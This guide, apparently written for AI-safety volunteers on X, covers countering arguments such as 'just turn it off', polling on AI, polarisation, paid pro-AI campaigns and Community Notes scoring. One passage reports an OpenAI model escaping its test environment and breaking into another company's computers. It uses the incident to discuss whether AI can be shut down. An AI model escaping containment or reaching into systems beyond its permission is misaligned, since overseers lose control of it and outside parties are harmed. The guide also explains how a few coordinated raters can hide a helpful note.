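Schmid and Betsch list five common techniques: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. Safety advocates can use them too. An advocate who demands proof that an AI system is completely safe sets an impossible expectation, and can be given the same answer as a vaccine denier who does so. Naming the fault in an argument is also more accurate than calling its author a denier, since many sceptics of AI risk are disputing a forecast rather than an established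 finding.

**It is worth giving one source**, though the evidence that links help is mixed. LSE's *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media* (2017) advises users to link to expert sources, and another Zika experiment by Vraga and Bode found that a correction needed a source to work on either Facebook or Twitter. Later, larger studies, including Stoeckel and colleagues', found no consistent benefit from adding a link.

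A source may still help a correction spread. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment with 754 people, who were more willing to share a fact-check than a simple rebuttal. The main reason to include a source is that it lets careful readers check the claim. Limiting a reply to one source is practical advice, not an experimental finding.

The advice to **concede what is right** also comes from practitioners. The closest experiment is *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), which asked 2,228 people whether they would share a false story and showed those who said yes a correction in direct or hedged wording. Hedging made almost no difference to whether they accepted the correction, and neither did a more detailed explanation. But the experiment didn't test concessions, which grant one point and dispute another instead of casting doubt on the whole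 correction, and its participants were the people being corrected, not onlookers. A concession should be brief and come with an answer, since an unanswered counterargument may lower readers' concern about AI risk.

**It is usually best to stop after one or two exchanges.** Schmid and Werner's advocates made two comments each, and no experiment shows what a third or fourth does for onlookers. The Change My View results also favour stopping early. Experienced posters advise stopping when a larger account uses the replies as material for further attacks instead of answering them. A sincere question from an onlooker is a good reason to continue.

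### Choosing which objection to answer

A volunteer choosing which posts to answer should know which objections are common. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans what they thought of the statement and why. The researchers sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. One answer could contain several objections.

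| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | What a reply has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | AI can deserve attention without outranking war or climate change |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | How a disaster could happen, or which lesser harms are serious |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Why preparation has to begin early |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | What could make control fail |
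| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Why a useful technology can also be dangerous |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | Why a system can do damage without feelings or consciousness |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Why an idea's appearance in fiction doesn't settle the matter |

The statement's wording probably inflated the top figure, because it invited a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and some of them may still want AI regulated. A volunteer who answers "other problems matter more" by comparing AI with nuclear war may provoke the same objection. The objection came from 43.3 percent of the younger half and 27.8 percent of the older half.

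The most common objection isn't necessarily the best one to answer. A person who puts climate change first may have no false belief to correct. Many of the objections about control rested on misunderstandings, such as the belief that a computer can only do what it was programmed to do. These look easier to correct, but Rethink Priorities didn't test whether correcting them changes anyone's view of the statement. People may also give a reason they thought of only after taking their position, and keep the position when that reason is refuted.

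The survey is also limited because its sample wasn't weighted to match the American population, and because AI has advanced so much since 2023 that "not yet" may now be less common. Only about 30 of the 342 people mentioned control at all, and one of them asked why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". But many of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey agreed with the off-switch argument, so it is more worth answering under a post that engineers read than under one for the general public.

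### Mockery and brevity

In March 2022 a bingo card of "bad AI alignment takes" circulated on Twitter. Each square contained an argument that safety advocates were tired of hearing, with no explanation of what was wrong with it. A writer on the safety side complained about the missing explanations and answered the card in a 14-point thread. None of the points addressed the most common objection in Rethink Priorities' later survey, which was that other problems matter more. The card recorded the arguments that annoyed safety advocates, and these are a poor guide to what most doubters think.

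The card let people who already agreed laugh together, but an onlooker who half believed the claim in one of the squares learned only that safety advocates found it ridiculous. The thread gave that onlooker a reason to reconsider. For instance, its answer to the argument that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction was that an event's appearance in fiction is not evidence for or against the event happening. Two sentences are enough for that answer because the error is purely one of logic.

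Brevity weakened the replies more where the argument depended on facts or several steps of reasoning. The thread's author answered the claim that AI will never be smarter than humans by saying that computers already beat people at chess and arithmetic, and that evolution didn't design human brains for science. A sceptic could accept both points and still doubt that AI would match people at everything else. The author also dismissed one moral theory as silly and linked to a longer critique, but Vraga and Bode note that most people never open links on social media, so many readers would have seen only the dismissal. Another reply said, without explaining how, that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would work terribly. The author acknowledged that the answers were cursory.

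### "We can always just turn it off"

Suppose a post with 200,000 views says, "We can always just turn it off." A poor reply might read:

> Lol, "just turn it off." You have an off switch too, genius. A superintelligence would obviously copy itself and kill everyone before you reached the plug. Experts agree this could end humanity. Maybe read one paper before posting.

A better one also fits within 280 characters:

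> An off switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and can reach every copy. You're right that companies can shut down models they run. But this summer an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and got into another company's computers: [link]

The poor reply opens by repeating the bad argument, so someone who reads only the first line just sees that argument again. The better reply starts with the two conditions an off switch depends on, which also identifies the error of assuming that both will always hold.

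"You have an off switch too" makes a reasonable point, that a capable opponent might act first, but an onlooker who doesn't know the longer argument will probably take it as a joke or a threat. The claim that a superintelligence would "obviously" kill everyone skips several disputed steps, and a sceptic who doubts any one of them can reject the whole claim. The better reply makes a smaller claim that is easier to defend.

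"Experts agree" is misleading, because experts disagree widely about the risk. The better reply instead cites an event that readers can look up, the Hugging Face break-in, and links to a report. It also concedes that companies can shut down the models they run, but limits the concession to those models, because a developer can't recall a model whose files are already public. It leaves out the insults as well. Schmid and Werner found that hostility reduced a reply's persuasive effect only a little but made its writer seem much less competent.

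An informed sceptic can make a strong case that the incident shows a test environment was badly secured, but is weak evidence about whether people can turn AI off. A model can break into another company's computers without moving there, and if this one kept running on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI could still have cut it off. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, so a runaway copy would have few places to run, and their owners would probably notice the cost. Developers can also release systems gradually, watch for small failures and improve the controls before a large one occurs.

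Much of this is right, and the volunteer should say so:

> Fair, breaking in isn't the same as moving in. What worries me is noticing late, when a stolen copy is already running elsewhere or a hospital can't work without the system. Longer version here: [link]

The disagreement is now about how cheap advanced models will be to run, how well companies will protect them, and whether early failures will be small enough to learn from. Two more posts won't settle any of that, so this is a good place to stop. Onlookers have seen that "just turn it off" depends on conditions that may not hold, and have also seen the best reasons to think they will. Some may reasonably agree with the sceptic.

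### Making the sound argument on its own

The volunteer could instead write a separate post that never mentions the bad argument:

> Before a hospital or power company relies on an AI system, it should practise switching the system off. An off switch doesn't help if nobody can find every copy of the system, or if the hospital can't run without it.

This version doesn't expose anyone to the original post and gives its author nothing to answer. It also makes a positive proposal, as the op-eds that changed attitudes did, though in far less space. The main drawback is that people who read "just turn it off" may never see this version, whereas a reply appears directly beneath the original post.

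*Correcting What's True* gives a reason to avoid quote posts that call the argument wrong. In half the study's feeds, the person who shared the story also called it bogus, and this did not reduce belief in it. About 30 percent of the students who saw that label remembered it correctly, and roughly a third thought the person had endorsed the story. Vraga and Bode advise people to share good information or a correction instead of linking to the false claim.

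No experiment has compared a reply with a separate post for arguments about AI. There is a small clue in Schmid and Betsch's results, where advocates who simply gave the facts did about as well as those who exposed the denier's technique. But their audience had just heard the denier, like someone reading replies and unlike someone scrolling through a feed. A reply is probably better when one post has a large audience and the volunteer arrives early. If many small accounts are making the same argument, a separate post can answer them all without giving any of them more readers.

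## Posting to divided audiences

The onlookers who see a volunteer's post belong to two audiences. Most Americans worry about AI but take no part in the arguments about it on X. The people who argue there every day fall into camps, and many of them treat a new argument partly as a clue to its author's camp. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers", a mocking name for people who warn of catastrophe.

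### A worried public

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of randomly sampled American adults. In every survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38 percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

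In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). On X, the people who think AI is moving too fast and those who think it is too slow can look evenly matched, so anyone who judges public opinion by the replies there will badly overestimate how many Americans want AI to move faster.

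Many of the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, though, presumably think extinction is unlikely but bad enough to worry about. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33 percent said the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction.

Democrats now worry more than Republicans on each measure in the table. The last row, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), calls for more caution because anyone can join YouGov's panel. Roser excluded polls of that kind as prone to bias.

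| View (2026) | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 56% | 49% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | 40% | 24% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% |

### What is left to persuade people of

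Most Americans also want AI regulated. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A volunteer therefore gains little by persuading the average American that AI is risky or needs regulating.

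It is less clear how much priority people give AI risk. Someone who tells a pollster they are very concerned about human survival may still vote entirely on the price of housing. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could give both answers because the poll didn't ask them to choose. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose among messages, extinction came last. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), so a volunteer whose main fear is loss of control still has to persuade people to share it.

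Agreement on "safety standards" also leaves open who writes them, which models they cover and what happens to a company that fails to meet them. The dispute over SB 1047's shutdown provision was about such details. About half of Americans think it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China. A person who supports standards in general may oppose a particular bill after hearing that it would help China.

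A post can also aim to give people who already worry about AI better reasons for their view. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that people relate AI to *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody. A person whose worry rests on a film may drop it the first time somebody mocks the film. Someone who understands why an off switch might fail can answer the mockery, and is also better able to notice when a proposed law wouldn't help. Giving people better reasons doesn't show up in polls as a change of mind, but it may make their view last longer.

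### How an argument becomes a badge

An argument becomes a badge when people use it to tell which side someone is on. For example, if one party's supporters say more often than the other's that outsiders should test AI models before release, readers begin to guess a speaker's party from that claim. Members of the other party then risk looking disloyal if they agree, so they have a motive to look for faults. Eventually many people accept or reject the claim according to who makes it, and new evidence about testing changes few minds. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because it is sensible to follow people one trusts on subjects one has no time to study.

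Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) is the clearest sign that this is happening to AI. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026, those figures were 49 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed.

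AI became much more capable in those three years, so conservative Republicans probably didn't become less worried because of evidence about the technology. Cues from political leaders are a more plausible reason, since strong partisans tend to follow them most closely. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development. But Pew's figures can't establish the cause, and Democrats may also have responded to real developments. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 percent in two years.

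Americans' views on AI are still far from fully sorted by party. About half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and about four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle it. A volunteer can still discuss AI risk with most people without seeming to speak for a party, and has good reason to keep the subject from becoming more partisan.

### What happens when people see the other side's posts

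Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested whether seeing opposing views on Twitter brings people closer together. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection from each party $11 to follow, for a month, an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side. To check whether people were reading, they set weekly quizzes worth up to $18 more.

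Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who didn't. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 who answered every quiz question about the messages correctly. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

This looks like the backfire effect that larger studies of corrections failed to find. But a correction disputes one claim, and these accounts delivered about 700 messages on general politics, often from prominent people whom the reader may already have disliked. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but suggested that messages from ordinary people might work better. The result is little cause for concern for a volunteer who gives reasons against one argument, but more for someone whose account mixes AI safety with daily attacks on the other party.

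Three later experiments changed what X users saw in their feeds. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the For You feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to For You moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't measurably change their party loyalty or their hostility toward the other party.

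That combination is encouraging for volunteers because it means people can change their minds about a policy without changing sides. Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because For You leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch. If so, a volunteer may gain considerably more from a new follower than from someone who reads a single post.

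*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hostile posts in particular. In summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension for ten days. An AI model flagged posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added about 11 a day to other people's. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

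People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing more hostile posts also raised anger by about five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a longer test with 9,386 people on X, Facebook and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which favoured constructive posts, added reliable news or made similar changes. The alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by an average of 1.5 degrees. Ranking constructive posts higher had a significant effect only when the feed also ranked insults and outrage lower.

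Changing whole feeds for months had only this small effect, so one courteous account is unlikely to make X noticeably less hostile. The experiments measured feelings about political parties. The AI camps are newer and smaller, so their members may be easier or harder to reconcile than Democrats and Republicans.

### Where conservatives and liberals agree

In dial tests by Engagious in August 2026, both conservatives and liberals accepted a rule that would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This suggests one way to reply without sounding partisan. When someone argues that we can just switch AI off, a volunteer could ask whether the law should make companies show that their switch works. Someone who trusts off switches has little reason to object, and the conversation moves from a forecast to a policy that both parties' supporters seem to like.

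An opposing script that promised large gains in health, food production and the economy impressed neither group. Participants found many of the promises hard to believe and didn't accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use. This is weak evidence about how accelerationist arguments do in general, since a committed accelerationist might have written a better script.

The groups had different worries about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. So "AI companies should have to report serious accidents" is probably better for a mixed audience than "we need to regulate AI". Readers can judge it without first deciding how they feel about government.

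Conservatives were also more concerned that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that America would restrain itself and China would not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A volunteer who treats the China objection as an industry talking point would miss that many people who raise it may want the same treaty the volunteer wants.

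### The dispute over tone

People in AI safety disagree about how angry their public writing should be. In one forum exchange, a participant complained that a well-known critic of AI companies had posted hundreds of tweets full of insults and sneering. A defender of the critic replied that the complainant was aggressive on Twitter too, and counted more swear words in the complainant's tweets than in the critic's, although the critic had tweeted about 16 times as much. The complainant objected to this measure because they considered swearing about a group much milder than an elaborate attack on one person's character.

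At least two of the insults came from arguments about Israel and British politics. The defender thought this excused them, since those subjects were already heated. But it also shows how warnings about AI can accidentally become associated with one political side. Readers who dislike the critic's politics see the insults and the warnings under the same name, and may reject both.

One argument for posting angrily is that it shows sincerity. Someone who believes that a company is risking everyone's life, but writes about it in a detached tone, gives readers a reason to doubt that belief. On this view, people who threaten society deserve open condemnation, and a polite post understates how serious the matter is. Anger may also help if most Americans are already worried but aren't acting, because angry people may be more likely to call a legislator or join a campaign. Many readers would share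 the anger, since Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Defenders of harsh language add that politeness rules burden some people more than others. In any community, people who attack a shared belief have to be painstakingly courteous before anyone listens, while a respected member who is rude gets the benefit of the doubt. The extra care takes dissenters time that nobody else notices. Some recommend treating an angry post as a sign that its author thinks something they care about is under threat, and asking about that before objecting to the tone.

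The case against anger is that a volunteer mostly needs the trust of people who don't yet agree. Insults give those people no reason to change their minds, and the loss of perceived competence that Schmid and Werner measured could discourage readers from coming back. Some people in AI safety also fear that the public will choose sides early, based on who seems sane, and then stick with that choice. They would rather have a few calm, well-prepared spokespeople than many furious ones.

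Attention is a poor measure of a post's success with a divided audience. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment showing that toxic posts draw more engagement, but engagement includes replies from people who object. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports an experiment in which opposing comments on an organisation's posts increased attention, but readers gave the organisation $2.60 (about 10 percent) less and their racial attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations away from its position. A volunteer whose post provokes an argument may therefore get more views but lose supporters because of the opposing comments. The finding also suggests that volunteers can weaken support for a bad argument by posting opposing comments under it.

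Volunteers who stay polite to avoid abuse will probably get some anyway. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of political hostility on X, reports that the hostility accounts receive doesn't simply match the hostility they post. Replies across party lines better explained the hostility they received, and a volunteer answering an accelerationist is in a similar position.

The evidence favours a calm tone for replies meant to persuade undecided onlookers. The evidence for calm is weaker for posts meant to rouse people who already agree, because none of these experiments measured whether angry posts about AI lead anyone to act. Even in those posts, a volunteer can criticise a company's decision angrily without insulting its staff, some of whom may be privately uneasy about it.

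One proposal addresses the conflict between the camps more directly. Volunteers would correct a bad argument from the safety side against accelerationists whenever they would have corrected the same argument aimed at the safety side. This shows onlookers that the volunteers care about accuracy, and it makes arguments less useful for signalling which side someone is on. It may not reduce general hostility much. In Stray and colleagues' study, a feed of posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, and people reported a somewhat worse experience.

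### Paid campaigns

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X have probably received money over more than a year to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. The articles included defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers", and most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct.

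One disclosed advertisement carried the name of Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston connect the super PAC to several meme accounts, including one on X called "Doomers are dumb". In October 2025 that account switched from general jokes to posts about AI and began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who had started posting about AI the same day. The timing suggests somebody may have staged both sides of the argument.

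Build American AI has also hired lifestyle influencers. They first praised American AI in posts about daily life and later warned about China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a summary of a *WIRED* investigation. Some creators refused the work. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, reports an offer of $5,000 for one TikTok video. OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to either group and had given them no money.

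The safety side has political funding too. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections, while Public First, which supports stricter oversight, hoped to raise $50 million and had a $20 million pledge from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders before the midterms, including Anthropic's money. An accelerationist can fairly point out that a leading AI company funds the campaign for stricter rules.

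Much of the election money pays for advertisements that don't discuss AI. Leading the Future chose to advertise on whatever matters to local voters, even if that meant never mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Rebuttals on X can't answer advertisements like these, which make no claims about AI.

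An unpaid volunteer can't match such campaigns for volume. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that drew 10 to 12 million views, or about five cents a view, and collected most of its 500,000 "grassroots" supporters that way. At that price, an ordinary post with 1,000 views is worth about $50, and a volunteer would have to write about 11,000 such posts to get as many views. The comparison is rough because these advertisements ran on Google's and Meta's services rather than X.

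Volunteers have the advantage of meaning what they write and being able to answer questions about it, but readers can't see this unless the volunteers write under a consistent identity and disclose any job or funding connected with AI safety. Paid accounts have a reason not to concede, so replying to one is worthwhile only for the sake of onlookers. When many accounts share the same little-known article within a few days, a volunteer might suspect a campaign and answer the article once, in a separate post. Calling a particular person a paid shill without evidence risks making a false accusation that others have to correct, since many people hold the same opinions without being paid.

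## How a community note is written, scored and displayed

A reply appears as soon as its author posts it, but a community note appears only after enough other contributors rate it helpful. The note's writer doesn't need any followers.

### Earning the right to write

To become a contributor, a person needs a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). X reviews applications periodically, so an eligible person may still have to wait. Anyone who opened an account because of the 2024 proposal could not have written a note for at least six months.

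New contributors can rate notes but can't write them. Each has a score called Rating Impact, which goes up when their rating of a note matches the status the note eventually receives and down when it doesn't. In *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, Twitter announced in 2022 that newcomers would start at zero and could write once they reached five. Mohammadi and colleagues give the same threshold. If raters repeatedly reject a contributor's notes, the contributor loses points and can temporarily lose the right to write.

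Suppose each rating that matches a note's outcome adds a point, each miss subtracts one, and a newcomer matches four times in five. The newcomer gains 0.6 points per decided note on average, so reaching five points takes about eight decided notes. Only about one note in seven gets a decision, so a newcomer who picked notes at random would have to rate about 60. Picking notes that already have many ratings should be quicker.

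The system rewards newcomers for predicting what a mixed group of raters will accept. Making these predictions is useful practice for writing notes, but the reward also gives people a reason to suppress an unusual opinion that may be correct. Contributors write under aliases that readers can't connect to their X profiles, so a successful note doesn't bring its writer new followers.

### Asking someone else to write

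People who can't write notes can request them. According to X's *Request a Note*, a help page from the feature's pilot stage, anyone with a verified phone number could make up to five requests a day. X alerted its "top writers" once a post had five requests or one request per 25,000 views, whichever was more, and kept the alert up for 24 hours. A post with 200,000 views therefore needed eight requests. X expected to change these numbers.

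Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes for X, describe the current criteria for top writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A top writer's all-time count of displayed notes must exceed their count of rejected notes by at least ten, and by at least 4 percent of the notes that count toward the score. Only 3.5 percent of the humans who wrote notes in June 2026 qualified. At recent average rates, a human writer gains about five displayed notes, net of rejections, for every 100 written, so reaching ten would take about 200 notes.

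Requesting a note takes little effort, and requests do seem to get top writers' attention. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) analysed 1.1 million notes and requests from June 2024 to May 2025 and found that top writers responded much faster when X displayed the requests. But *Request a Note* (the academic study, not X's help page of the same name) found that requests led top contributors to write notes on only 12 percent of 98,685 requested posts. Raters found those notes more helpful than others.

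### Drafting the note

The writer states whether the post is misleading, selects reasons such as a factual error or missing context, and adds a short explanation with a link to a source. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account of running an automated writer, describes the link as a requirement, but the R Street Institute found one in only 87.8 percent of human notes. Some of the notes without a link may argue that a post needs no correction.

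Suppose a post says that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have made developers shut down every copy of an openly released model. A note might read:

> The bill's shutdown duty covers only models "controlled by a developer." It would not have required developers to shut down copies that other people run. [link to the bill]

This note contains no opinion on whether the bill was wise or whether AI is dangerous. Raters often object to such opinions, as the R Street Institute's breakdown of "not helpful" ratings shows. A rater could give several reasons for one rating.

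| Reason for a "not helpful" rating | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Misses key points | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| Note not needed | 42.4% | 50.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 39.2% | 28.4% |
| Argumentative or biased | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Incorrect | 31.6% | 31.9% |
| Sources missing | 25.5% | 25.3% |

Raters complained about opinion in human notes more often than about errors. The bot's operator had hoped to add background to election rumours, such as research on how rare voter fraud is, but found that raters frequently rejected anything beyond a narrow answer to the claim. A volunteer who adds a sentence on why AI risk deserves attention will probably make the note less likely to appear.

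### The three statuses

Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software then gives it one of three statuses:

- **Helpful.** X shows the note to everyone who sees the post.
- **Not Helpful.** Raters have rejected the note, and X doesn't show it to the public.
- **Needs More Ratings.** The software hasn't found agreement either way, and only contributors can see the note.

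In practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. Neither status is permanent. In the R Street Institute's data, 64,971 human notes had received a decision at some point, but 51,248 still had one when the study ended, so about a fifth apparently lost theirs. The author of a corrected post can ask for another review. X's staff can't edit a note.

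### How the bridging algorithm works

During the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve of notes by people who shared their politics, so the larger side had an advantage. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the bridging algorithm to deal with this. It models every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

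A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. μ is the general average across all ratings. The rater's term, iᵤ, is higher for people who rate generously. The note's term, iₙ, is higher for notes that people like more than the rest of the formula predicts. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

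The software estimates scores from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics. It searches for the set of scores that best reproduces the ratings, while penalising large note terms more heavily than large viewpoint scores. So when people on one side love a note and people on the other side hate it, the software attributes most of the enthusiasm to viewpoint, and iₙ stays low.

X displays a note when iₙ passes a threshold, which X's guide has long listed as 0.40 for the main model. X also runs additional checks and often changes its scoring rules, so a contributor who needs the exact current rule can find it in the published code.

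Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them lean one way and 20 lean the other.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the 80 | 70% | 90% |
| Found helpful by the 20 | 70% | 10% |
| Result of a majority vote | 70% | 74% |
| Result with both sides weighted equally | 70% | 50% |

Note B wins the vote because 72 of the 80 people on one side and two of the 20 on the other like it, but Note A wins if the two sides count equally.

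The formula gives the same ranking. Let the 80 have a viewpoint score of +1 and the 20 a score of −1, set μ at 0.25, and ignore differences in generosity. Both sides give Note A an average of 0.70, so its viewpoint score is zero and its own term is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. For Note B, the two sides' averages give

0.90 = 0.25 + iₙ + fₙ

0.10 = 0.25 + iₙ − fₙ

Adding these lines gives iₙ = 0.25, which makes fₙ = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.40 for iₙ, X would show Note A but not Note B. Recruiting 80 more raters who think like the first 80 would raise Note B's share of the vote to 81 percent but leave its iₙ at 0.25.

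Real raters have viewpoints all along a scale, not just at its two ends. The software also pulls every score toward zero until a note has enough ratings to justify a larger one, so a note with only four ratings scores low even if all four are positive.

The viewpoint score measures whatever divides raters most across all notes, which is largely party politics. Accelerationists and AI safety advocates don't divide neatly by party, so a note about AI could pass with support from both parties even if accelerationists or safety advocates dislike it.

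### How a few raters can hide a good note

Because the bridging algorithm weights the two sides equally, each rater on the smaller side has more influence. Suppose five more people join the 20 on that side and rate Note A as not helpful, whatever they think of it. Support on that side falls from 70 percent (14 in 20) to 56 percent (14 in 25), and the average of the two sides falls to 63 percent. The note's term falls to 0.38, just below the threshold, so these five raters have hidden a note that 70 of the other 100 found helpful.

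The same five people would have failed if they had joined the larger side, because they would have lowered the term only to about 0.43. They also couldn't have got Note B displayed, because five favourable ratings from the smaller side would have raised its term only to 0.34. The example keeps everyone's viewpoint score fixed, but X's software would recalculate the scores as ratings came in.

Truong and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the simulated algorithm was very sensitive to biased raters, such as people who mark down notes by political opponents. Even a small fraction of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. In a simulation, the researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful, so they can count the ones the algorithm wrongly hides. Nobody can count these as cleanly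 among real notes, and the simulations don't show how often such raters are active on X.

But some groups do try to change a note's status by organizing raters. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case in which an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note correcting it became Helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note went back to Needs More Ratings. Notes can lose their status without a campaign, so the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 other times when this channel or another told its subscribers how to rate notes.

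AI safety volunteers who organised their friends to rate notes would be doing the same thing. The ratings would also help their notes less than they might expect, because the algorithm gives less weight to support from people who usually agree.

### How many notes appear, and how soon

The R Street Institute study covers all 423,915 notes in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | Human notes | AI notes |
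|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 392,451 | 31,464 |
| Display rate | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Display rate for notes on politics | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Rejected as Not Helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Median time to a decision | 6.3 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Ratings consumed per displayed note | 908 | 304 |

Most notes never appear because they never get a decision. Among the notes that did get one, raters approved 68.5 percent of those written by humans and 88.8 percent of those written by AI. If a volunteer's note doesn't appear, that doesn't necessarily mean raters thought it was bad.

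A lack of raters only partly explains why notes stay in Needs More Ratings. X's software also has a filter, labelled FIRM_REJECT, that blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, according to the R Street Institute. A blocked note can keep that status even if it has dozens of ratings, most of them favourable. The institute's study is inconsistent about whether later support from the other side can unblock the note.

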